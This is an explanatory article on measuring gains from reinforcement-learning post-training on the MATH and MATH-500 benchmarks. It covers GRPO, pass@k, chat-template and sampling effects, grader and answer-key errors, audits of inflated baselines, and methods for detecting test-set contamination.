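# Evaluating reasoning-model post-training on the MATH benchmark: contamination, pass@k and small accuracy gains

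## What the MATH benchmark measures and how it is used after reinforcement learning

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution and one short final answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced it as a test that language models of the time could not pass, and for a few years it served mainly to rank models against each other. Researchers who train an existing language model further on mathematics problems now test it on MATH before and after, usually on a 500-problem subset called MATH-500, and report the difference as the gain from their method. The further training is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

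### The problems

Many of the problems in MATH come from the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, contests for strong secondary-school students. Hendrycks and colleagues split the problems into a training set of 7,500 and a test set of 5,000. They labelled each problem by subject (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra or precalculus) and by difficulty within that subject, from level 1 to level 5. Level 1 problems are about as hard as the opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, and AIME problems are level 5.

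In one MATH problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows in one way and two different colours in $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ ways, so the solution ends in $\boxed{7}$. The box is a LaTeX command that marks the final answer, and a grading program compares its contents with the answer key. To keep the comparison simple, formatting rules require probabilities to be written as reduced fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. The grader ignores spaces and units, and it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

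MATH scores depend only on the final boxed answer. In one solution that Hendrycks and colleagues reprint, a small model has to find the least value of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ for positive numbers with $a > b$ and $ab = 8$. Its inequalities do not follow from one another, but its final answer, 8, is correct. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model reaches the right short answer, which usually goes along with mathematical skill but does not show whether the reasoning was valid.

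For a human comparison, the same team gave six university students 20 test problems each, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and made small arithmetic errors on the other two.

### MATH-500 and the two splits

The 500-problem subset was a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. They wanted to train reward models, which score solutions, on human judgements of each step. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 such judgements. They were collecting labels on several solutions to the same training problem and worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set. They picked the 500 problems left for testing uniformly at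 random, and the mix of subjects and levels closely matches that of the full test set.

Two incompatible splits of MATH are now in use, one with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and the other with 12,000 and 500. Copies of the second are easy to find, such as the one hosted by Hugging Face user zzy1123. A model trained on the 12,000 problems has already seen 90% of the original test set, so only the remaining 500 problems, known as MATH-500, are a fair test for it.

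Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 percentage points, and a single problem matters more in smaller subsets. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, counts only 43 problems at level 1, so 95 to 97% accuracy at that level means one or two failures.

### Training with a reward that a program can check

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was used to build DeepSeek-R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and may or may not answer a question. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on example prompts with good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. All training after pre-training is called post-training.

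Reinforcement learning can start from either kind of model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied it last, after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between pairs of responses. They also gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward only if a program verifies that its response is correct. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Mathematics problems with short answers suit RLVR well because much the same program can assign rewards in training and score answers in the test.

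The commonest algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer should expect. GRPO drops that network and compares answers to the same problem with each other. Suppose the model tries the marble problem four times:

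| Boxed answer | Where it went wrong | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | nowhere | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6 | leaves out the yellow pair | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | counts three yellow pairs instead of one | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | treats all six marbles as different | 0 | −0.58 |

The relative score, or advantage, of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

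$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here the mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.43. The update then makes every token of the first answer somewhat more likely and every token of the other three somewhat less likely. The update also limits how far one batch can move the model, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy.

A rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If three of the four answers had been right, each would have scored only +0.58, and the single failure −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to learning in that round. The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. The score applies to the whole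 answer, so a solution that reaches 7 despite mistakes gets the same score as a clean one, and its mistakes are reinforced too.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that real runs use bigger groups because the method learns only from comparing answers within a group. Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question but scored them with a learned reward model, so the first GRPO run was not strictly RLVR.

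### One model, several scores

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and whoever runs the test has to decide how to turn those into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one answer per problem, which should be the same every time. In practice, the output can vary. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a study of training without answer keys, reports greedy results, but the widely used inference software vLLM returned different outputs for the same input at different batch sizes. The researchers had to fix the batch size at 128 to keep their evaluations consistent.

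The alternative is to sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting controls how adventurous the draw is, with 0 amounting to greedy decoding. Sampling leads to the standard measure, pass@1, which is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model solves problem $i$ on a single attempt, then over $N$ problems

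$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Evaluators can't observe $p_i$ directly, so they sample several answers per problem and average the results. Liquid AI, a company that publishes test results for compressed versions of language models, samples five answers to each MATH-500 problem at temperature 0.6, for a total of 2,500 answers.

Sampled pass@1 and greedy decoding can give different results for the same training run. If the starting model solves a problem 60% of the time and the trained model solves it 90% of the time, pass@1 on that problem rises by 0.3. A greedy test scores each model either 0 or 1, and quite possibly gives both a 1, showing no improvement.

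Other reported figures can be mistaken for pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so it is never lower than pass@1. Majority voting takes the most common answer among many samples. With 64 samples per problem, it raised the final DeepSeekMath model's MATH score from 51.7% to 60.9%. Best-of-N uses a reward model to select one of N answers. The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported on their 500 problems is a best-of-N figure, selected from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, so it gives little information about how often the underlying model was right on one try.

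### From 7% to 99%

In 2021, the best accuracy Hendrycks and colleagues achieved on MATH was 6.9%, from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with extensive extra training on mathematics. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% when prompted with eight solved examples. GPT-2's accuracy fell to 5.3% when it was asked to write out its working before answering. Extrapolating from model size alone, the team estimated that 40% accuracy would take about $10^{35}$ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. The newsletter Import AI (2021) covered the release under a headline about "the unbeatable MATH benchmark".

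| Year | Model | Score | How the model was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | MATH, final answer only |
| 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | MATH, one worked solution |
| 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Base, 7 billion | 36.2% | MATH, one worked solution |
| 2024 | DeepSeekMath-RL, 7 billion | 51.7% | MATH, one worked solution |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 95.9% | MATH-500, pass@1 |
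| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | MATH-500, pass@1 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 99.4% | MATH-500 |

The forecast about parameters was wrong, but the remark about algorithms held up rather well. After training on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, DeepSeekMath's base model beat Minerva, a Google model 77 times its size. Instruction tuning then raised its score to 46.8%, and GRPO raised it to 51.7%, making it the first open model above 50%. Most of the performance now comes from writing out the working, which had lowered GPT-2's accuracy.

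The last row is from Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, a continually updated table from a company that tests models independently. GPT-5 scores 99.4%, just ahead of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 mini at 99.2%. All three models date from 2025. GPT-5 leaves only three of the 500 problems unsolved, so MATH is no longer useful for ranking the strongest models.

In 2026, MATH is still used mainly in papers that compare training methods on small open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, are typical. They propose a way to allocate the sampling budget in RLVR that uses less compute, train two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on the MATH training split, and compare their method with its rivals on MATH-500 and several other tests. MATH is practical for this work because it comes with a training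 set of the same kind as the test, a program can mark the answers, and there are years of earlier results to compare against. Small models are affordable to train, and they also tend to start far enough below the maximum score for a better training method to produce a visible gain.

### From a higher score to better reasoning

Researchers usually take a higher score on these 500 competition problems to show that training has made the model reason better. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is a fairly strong example of this argument. On the easier levels of MATH, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while on level 5 it climbed from about 55% to 90% during training. The answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had drawn out new reasoning strategies.

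A 35-point rise on the hardest problems needs explaining, but most of the gains that researchers now debate are much smaller and are weaker evidence of better reasoning. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. The largest Tülu 3 model scored 63.4% on MATH after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference training and 67.3% after RLVR. The final score was therefore 7.4 points above the preference-trained model's but only 3.9 points above the supervised fine-tuned model's. A model can also score higher without reasoning better, by putting its answers in the required box more reliably, by recalling problems it has already seen or, because the test is short, by luck.

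Even when the gain is real, researchers disagree about what the training does. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that existing base models can solve nearly every MATH-500 problem given 1,024 attempts at each. They take this to mean that reinforcement learning, as most researchers practise it, mainly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already produce, so a rise in pass@1 on MATH-500 is not evidence that the model has learned a new skill.

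## Fix the starting score: prompts, sampling settings and grading

If the starting score on MATH-500 is ten points too low, the reported gain is ten points too high. Errors in the starting score tend to inflate the gain because training uses the same prompt format, token limit and grader throughout, and rewards only answers that satisfy all three. By the end, the trained model handles those conditions very well. The starting model hasn't been trained on them, so it may lose points for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. It may run out of tokens, leave out the box around its answer, or solve the problem and then make up another one. Training corrects these habits, and the resulting gain looks like better reasoning.

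It helps to split the score into three factors:

$$\text{score} = f \times a \times r$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that finish within the token limit and contain a box, $a$ is the share of those that are correct, and $r$ is the share of the correct ones that the grader accepts. The formula ignores wrong answers that the grader accepts, which are rare with the usual grading programs. Only $a$ measures mathematical ability. If training raises $f$ from 75% to 95% while $a$ stays at 80% and $r$ at 100%, the score rises from 60% to 76% without any improvement in the model's mathematics.

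### Chat templates and worked examples

The chat template has the largest measured effect on MATH-500 scores. It is the fixed text that software puts around a question before passing it to the model, with a marker before the question to open the user's turn and another after it to open the assistant's turn. Instruction tuning trains a model on text in this form, but pre-training mostly doesn't, so a base model may continue a templated question much less sensibly than a plain one.

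Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the same models on MATH-500 with and without their official templates. These are the scores with greedy decoding and a limit of 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Without template | With template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% | −21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% | −27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | −1.4 |
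| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | −4.8 |

Both base models lose more than 20 points, while their instruction-tuned versions lose less than two. A team that tests and then trains a Qwen base model with the template could therefore report a 20-point gain just from training the model to handle the markers. Wu and colleagues think this is largely what happens. When they ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it already had without the template.

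Leaving the template off can also lower the starting score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared three formats: a mathematical instruction inside the template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the instruction inside the template and consistently worse with the bare question. Base models can score poorly without a template too. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the base version of Llama3.1-8B scored 1.6% without one.

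Standardising an evaluation removes many accidental differences between models, but it can still underestimate some of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model with the same software and hardware, and the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. The base model probably rarely produced an answer that the grader could parse, since instruction tuning is unlikely to have taught it 54 points' worth of mathematics.

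Few-shot prompting, an old remedy, puts a few solved problems before the question. These examples show a base model what a solution looks like, where to box the final answer and when to stop. A zero-shot test includes no examples.

Some settings change without anyone choosing them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in a less widely used language, reports a rate that fell from 24% in an earlier run to 1.1%. Rescoring the old outputs gave 24.1% again, which ruled out the scoring program as the cause. The chat template had switched off the model's reasoning trace, as it did unless someone set a flag. The faulty run took four hours on four GPUs and produced no crash or warning. The researchers caught the problem only because they had regenerated a known baseline on the same day as the new result, which is an easy check to copy.

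Other details matter less. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores by less than 2 points, as did splitting a model across two GPUs. Using a different published copy of the AIME problems, with the diagrams handled differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. These tests used AIME and a science benchmark, so the effects may differ in size on MATH. But MATH also encodes its diagrams as text, so both models should be tested on the same copy.

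### Token limit, temperature and top-p

A model that reaches the token limit before it writes its boxed answer gets no credit for the problem, even if its work so far is correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the limit for three small reasoning models and found that low limits reduced accuracy on all three benchmarks they used. The limits in published evaluations differ by a factor of about ten. For AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and LIMR teams, who each trained a model from Qwen2.5-Math with reinforcement learning, allowed about 3,000 tokens per answer, while most of the other teams in the same comparison allowed 32,768.

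A low token limit favours the model that writes shorter answers. If training shortens the answers, the trained model gains points at 3,000 tokens that might disappear at 30,000. A low limit hides part of the real gain when training lengthens the answers, as it did for R1-Zero. Not every truncated answer would have been correct, though, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers are more often wrong even when they finish.

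Besides the temperature, evaluators often set a cut-off called top-p. The software then samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, it never samples the least likely tokens, which together make up at most a tenth of the probability.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how sampling settings affect the accuracy of nine models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, changed a single model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p from 0 to 1, with the temperature at 0.8, changed it by up to 8 points. These are the largest changes across all three benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 has only 40, so the changes on MATH-500 are probably smaller.

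These nine models were all trained on long worked solutions, and they generally scored best at the higher temperatures. Base models can score worse as temperature rises. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template fell from 72.2% with greedy decoding to 68.5% when averaged over 16 samples at temperature 0.7, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.8% to 74.9% under the same change. Using one temperature for both the starting model and the trained model can therefore favor the trained model.

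Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This seems right if both models get the same amount of tuning, since researchers will otherwise tune their own model more. The tuning should also use problems outside the 500 test problems, because if researchers pick the best of eleven temperatures on the test itself, the resulting score will be partly due to luck.

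The trained and starting models must also get the same number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, describes a recurring pattern in which researchers give the trained model many attempts and the starting model only one or a few. Much of the reported improvement then comes from the extra attempts.

### Six starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

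In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some of these papers reported large gains from training on a single example or from rewards based only on the model's own confidence. For each paper, the auditors compared the starting model's reported score with the score for the same model in the official Qwen releases or in *A Sober Look*. The papers' starting scores were often far lower. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

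The audit compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so its explanations for the low baselines (bad formats, weak answer parsing, poorly chosen temperatures, short token limits, no worked examples) are informed guesses. Prabhu is also an author of *A Sober Look*, which supplied some of the reference scores.

Some of the comparisons set a zero-shot score after training against Qwen's few-shot score before it. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training. That is a reasonable standard for claims about improved reasoning. It matters less when a paper only compares two training methods applied to the same starting model, because both have the same baseline.

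The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the paper that reported gains from random and wrong rewards. It put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and reported a gain of 29.1 points with correct rewards, for a final score of 78.5%. (The audit quotes the gain as 28.8, which makes no difference here.) Other measurements of the same untrained model give very different starting points:

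| Source of the starting score | Conditions | Starting score | Gain if the trained model scores 78.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | template, mean of 16 samples | 48.8% | 29.7 |
| *Spurious Rewards* | the paper's own evaluation | 49.4% | 29.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | template, greedy | 50.6% | 27.9 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | standardised, mean of 3 runs | 64.3% | 14.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | no template, mean of 16 samples | 68.5% | 10.0 |
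| Wu and colleagues | no template, greedy | 72.2% | 6.3 |

With the standardised figure, the gain falls by about half, from 29.1 points to 14.2. The chat template is a likely cause of the gap between the two baselines, because the 49.4% is very close to the model's two chat-template scores. This explanation is also consistent with the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote, which reports that a reward for format alone raised the score by 16.4 points, about the same as the 14.9-point gap.

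When the auditors published their findings online, a commenter pointed out a weakness in the last column, which compares starting and trained scores from different evaluations. The better evaluation might raise both scores by 15 points, which would put the trained model at about 93% and leave the gain as large as before. Checking this would require running the same evaluation on both sets of weights. The commenter also thought 49% was quite believable for the base model, since Qwen's own report gives it only 55.4% with four worked examples.

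The auditors replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had put the model at 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500. They agreed that a joint re-evaluation would be best, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights were not public. They also narrowed their claim, saying that if better inference settings alone can raise the score this much, a rise after training isn't evidence of better reasoning. In the end, the commenter thought the seven papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, but did not conclude that they were false.

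That reading seems right. A flat 15-point bonus looks unlikely, because the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which had already learned the template, gained almost nothing when it was removed. In the standardised evaluation, three released models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, which is 12 to 15 points above the 64.3% baseline. So reinforcement learning on this model probably raises the standardised score by at least 10 points, but by far less than 29.

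### How a grader decides

A grading program for MATH usually works in four steps:

1. It searches the response for the final answer, normally the contents of the last box.
2. It tidies the text by removing spaces, dollar signs, units and similar clutter.
3. It compares the result with the answer key, character by character.
4. If they differ, it parses both into mathematical expressions and checks whether the two are equal.

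Suppose the answer key is $\frac{1}{2}$. A response that boxes the same LaTeX fraction passes at the third step, string comparison. Responses that box 1/2 or 0.5 don't match the key as strings, so they pass only if the grader has a fourth step that converts all three forms to the same number. Some graders skip that step and use only string comparison with a few hand-written rules for common cases.

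*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical grading set-up. The Skywork team extracts the answer that follows the reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, an open-source grader from Hugging Face. They compare the answer and the key as strings, and run Math-Verify's equivalence test only if the strings differ. They found it crucial to wrap the answer key in a box too, because parsing the bare key could change the expression. They also noticed that Math-Verify's behaviour changed between versions.

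Extraction, the first step, can do the most damage because the later steps can't recover an answer that the program fails to find. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite the Tülu 3 team's finding that the choice of extraction method can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

### How often graders are wrong

Rule-based graders rarely accept a wrong answer, but they do reject correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such graders on a strong model's answers to MATH problems. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers matched the key, and its judgments on MATH agreed closely with those of human annotators. Nearly all the answers that the graders accepted were correct (precision was essentially 1). However, a simple string-based grader rejected 8% of the correct answers (recall 0.92),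 and the Qwen and Hugging Face graders each rejected 5% (recall 0.95). One rejected answer was 45°, where the key had $\frac{\pi}{4}$. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a rule-based grader on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

A grader's error rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, and the grader rejects all 100 wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. The measured score is 76% instead of 80%. Of the 120 rejected answers, 20 were correct, so the grader is wrong about 5% of correct answers but about 17% of rejected ones. An audit in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. That is much higher than the figures from Huang and colleagues, but theirs are shares of correct answers, so the two can't be compared directly.

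To find out which answers cause grading problems, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 answer keys without changing their meaning and checked whether four grader configurations still accepted them. The best accepted 95.2% and the worst 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software, Math-Verify, one set up for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions, disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Most failures had nothing to do with difficult mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures, often because a full stop or a line break followed the answer. Two of the graders rejected 19% and 25% of the rewrites involving decimals and fractions.

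Xin's rates show that "we graded with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of grading. They can't be read as MATH points lost, because models don't write all these variants equally often. Xin also found a rare false acceptance. One grader accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, because it treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand.

Using a language model as the grader solves some of these problems but creates others. Gupta and Joshi report that one such grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested a better arrangement, a hybrid in which a second model checks only the answers that the rules have rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%.

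The grader can distort a measured gain if $r$, the share of correct answers that it accepts, differs between the two models. If $r$ is 0.95 for both, the measured gain is only 5% too small. But suppose both models solve 70% of the problems, and the starting model puts full stops and stray words in its boxes, so that $r$ is 0.85 for it and 0.95 for the trained model. The scores are then 59.5% and 66.5%, a 7-point gain that comes entirely from formatting. Huang and colleagues found that the grader's recall, $r$, tends to fall as models get stronger, which would instead make a real gain look smaller.

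### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the grader works but the answer key is wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for symbolic mathematics, puts the rate of labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks at up to 5 to 10%. In one OlympiadBench problem, the answer is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ but the key has a stray comma between the two parts, so a rule-based grader can't recognise a correct response. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including two popular sets of school word problems. Harder benchmarks also contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI reviewed its 350 FrontierMath problems with AI help in 2026 and found errors in 42% of them, revising 135 and removing 12.

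*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) provides some evidence about MATH itself. It looked for mislabelled items in RM-Bench, a test for reward models that takes some of its problems from MATH, and flagged 56 of the mathematical ones. Some involved only formatting preferences, but others were plainly wrong. In one item, the task is to write $0.72\overline{6}$ as a fraction. The correct answer is $\frac{109}{150}$, but the response labelled as correct gives $\frac{242}{333}$. This doesn't establish that MATH's answer key is wrong, because RM-Bench's labels come from matching model responses to the keys, and the matching could have failed.

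MATH-500 probably has few wrong answer keys. GPT-5's score of 99.4%, reported earlier, means that it disagreed with the key on only about three problems, and a model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake or by having memorised the key. Wrong keys also have little effect on a measured gain, since each one lowers both models' scores by the same 0.2 points. They matter more for scores near 100%, because they limit how high a model can score.

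An evaluator can check for all of these problems by reading the answers that the grader marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts such answers on physics benchmarks into three types. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound problem. A grader error is a correct answer that the grading program failed to recognise. A benchmark error comes from a faulty problem or answer key. For a model that scores 75% on MATH-500, an evaluator would need to read 125 answers, which would take perhaps a day.

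### Telling a format gain from a reasoning gain

The same outputs show how much of a gain comes from format. The evaluator sorts each model's responses into four groups: cut off by the token limit, finished without a boxed answer, boxed but wrong, and boxed and correct. If the first two groups shrink during training while the ratio of correct to wrong boxed answers stays the same, the model has mainly learned to finish its responses and box its answers.

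The counts also give a rough division of the gain. Leaving grader errors aside, the score is $f \times a$, and the change in it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta(fa) = \bar{a}\,\Delta f + \bar{f}\,\Delta a$$

where the bars stand for the average of the values before and after training. Take an invented case in which $f$ rises from 75% to 95% and $a$ from 64% to 80%. The score goes from 48% to 76%. Of the 28 points, $0.72 \times 20 = 14.4$ come from finishing and boxing more answers, and $0.85 \times 16 = 13.6$ come from getting more of the boxed answers right.

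This division is only approximate, because the missing answers are not a random sample. Models run out of tokens more often on hard problems. If training lets a model finish more of those, $a$ covers a harder set of problems than before, and the second term understates the improvement in mathematics. A truncated solution may also reflect a real failure to solve the problem, which changing the format would not fix.

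It is therefore worth trying to fix the format without training. The evaluator can raise the token limit for both models, add worked examples to the prompt, test the starting model with and without its template, and have a person or a second grader look for correct answers that the model did not put in the answer box. Any part of the gain that disappears under these changes did not need reinforcement learning. The rest no longer comes from an unfair starting score, though it could still come from memorised problems or luck.

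### What a report must state

Hochlehnert and colleagues ask researchers to release their code, prompts and outputs, and Chandak and colleagues add the trained weights, which would have settled the argument over Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At a minimum, a report should give the following for the starting model and the trained model separately, even where the entries are the same:

- the exact model version, and which copy of MATH-500 the team used
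- the full prompt, including the chat template, any flag that turns reasoning on or off, and the number of worked examples
- the token limit, and the number of answers that reached it
- temperature, top-p and any other sampling limits, how the team chose them, and the number of samples per problem
- the inference software with its version, and the hardware
- the grader with its version, its extraction settings and the version of its parsing library, which Xin found can also change the verdicts
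- the number of finished answers without a box, and the number of correct answers that the grader rejected in a hand-checked sample
- the source of the baseline: a new run in the same evaluation, or a number copied from another paper

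## Check the training data for test problems

A model can also gain points on MATH-500 because its training data contains test problems or close variants of them. Researchers call this contamination. MATH has been public since 2021, with worked solutions, so almost any large web crawl used for training probably contains some of it. An evaluator needs to find out how many of the 500 problems were in the training data, at what stage they were used, and how much of the gain that could explain.

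### How test problems get in

Some test problems are already in the pre-training data, so both the starting model and the post-trained model have seen them. This can make the measured gain too small or too large. If the starting model already answers memorised problems correctly, it has less room to improve. If it has memorised answers but rarely produces them, post-training may make it produce them more often, which inflates the gain.

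Other test problems are among those used for reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. Only the post-trained model has been trained on these, so every point they add counts as gain. One way this happens is by mixing up MATH's training and test splits. The mistake is harder to notice in merged public datasets, which combine older collections and often lose the record of where each problem came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of the main public datasets for RLVR in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*. They attribute 9,877 items to MATH, whose original training set has only 7,500 problems. The rest must be altered copies or problems from the original test set, and a dataset's name doesn't show which.

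A test set can also influence a result without being in any training data. A team may use MATH-500 scores to choose its prompts, sampling temperatures, learning rates or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Huang, Liu and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose checkpoints, so they left it out of the average scores they used to compare datasets. A team could avoid this problem by holding back a few hundred of the 12,000 training problems for such choices.

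### Matching text when the data is open

The simplest search is for exact copies. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every test problem and training item, then looks for matching hashes. This is fast and produces almost no false matches, but it misses a copy with even one extra space because the space changes the hash.

N-gram search looks for shared runs of *n* consecutive words, usually 13. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduced an open pre-training dataset, describes a typical procedure:

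1. Standardise the characters, convert everything to lower case and remove common words such as "the".
2. Cut each test problem into overlapping runs of 13 words, and discard boilerplate such as exam instructions.
3. Discard any run that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split, so that a match points to the test set in particular.
4. Scan the training data for the remaining runs.

MinHash finds texts that are similar overall. It treats each text as a set of words or short phrases and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$, which is the share of their combined contents that they have in common:

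$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of texts directly would take too long, so MinHash applies many hash functions to each set and stores only the smallest value from each. The share of functions for which two texts have the same smallest value estimates $J$. A common threshold for a duplicate is 0.8. MinHash can easily miss a problem quoted inside a long web page, because the rest of the page makes the union large and $J$ small.

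One short problem from MATH-500 is enough to defeat all of these methods. It asks how many integers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, and the answer is 7, because $n$ can be any divisor of 24 except 1. The original wording has 18 words and symbols, which makes six runs of 13. A training set might contain any of these variants:

| Training item | Answer | Shared runs of 13 | Jaccard similarity, single words |
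|---|---|---|---|
| The original with different spacing | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| The original with $3^{36}$ in place of $2^{24}$ | 8 | 0 of 6 | 0.89 |
| How many whole numbers $k \geq 2$ give a whole number when you take the $k$th root of $2^{24}$? | 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.13 |

The number $2^{24}$ is the thirteenth of the 18 words and symbols, so all six runs of 13 include it, and changing it leaves none that match. The reworded version shares only "how", "many", "a" and $2^{24}$ with the original, but it is the same problem with the same answer, so a model rewarded for solving it has practised on a test problem. Removing common words leaves only 11 words and symbols, too few for a run of 13, so an n-gram filter would miss even an exact copy unless it had a special rule for short problems.

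Finding reworded problems requires comparing meanings. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to search the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for equivalents of problems from two programming benchmarks, Codeforces and MBPP. They had a language model judge the closest candidates, then ran the standard filters on the confirmed pairs. Searching for shared runs of 13 words or tokens removed 6.1% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

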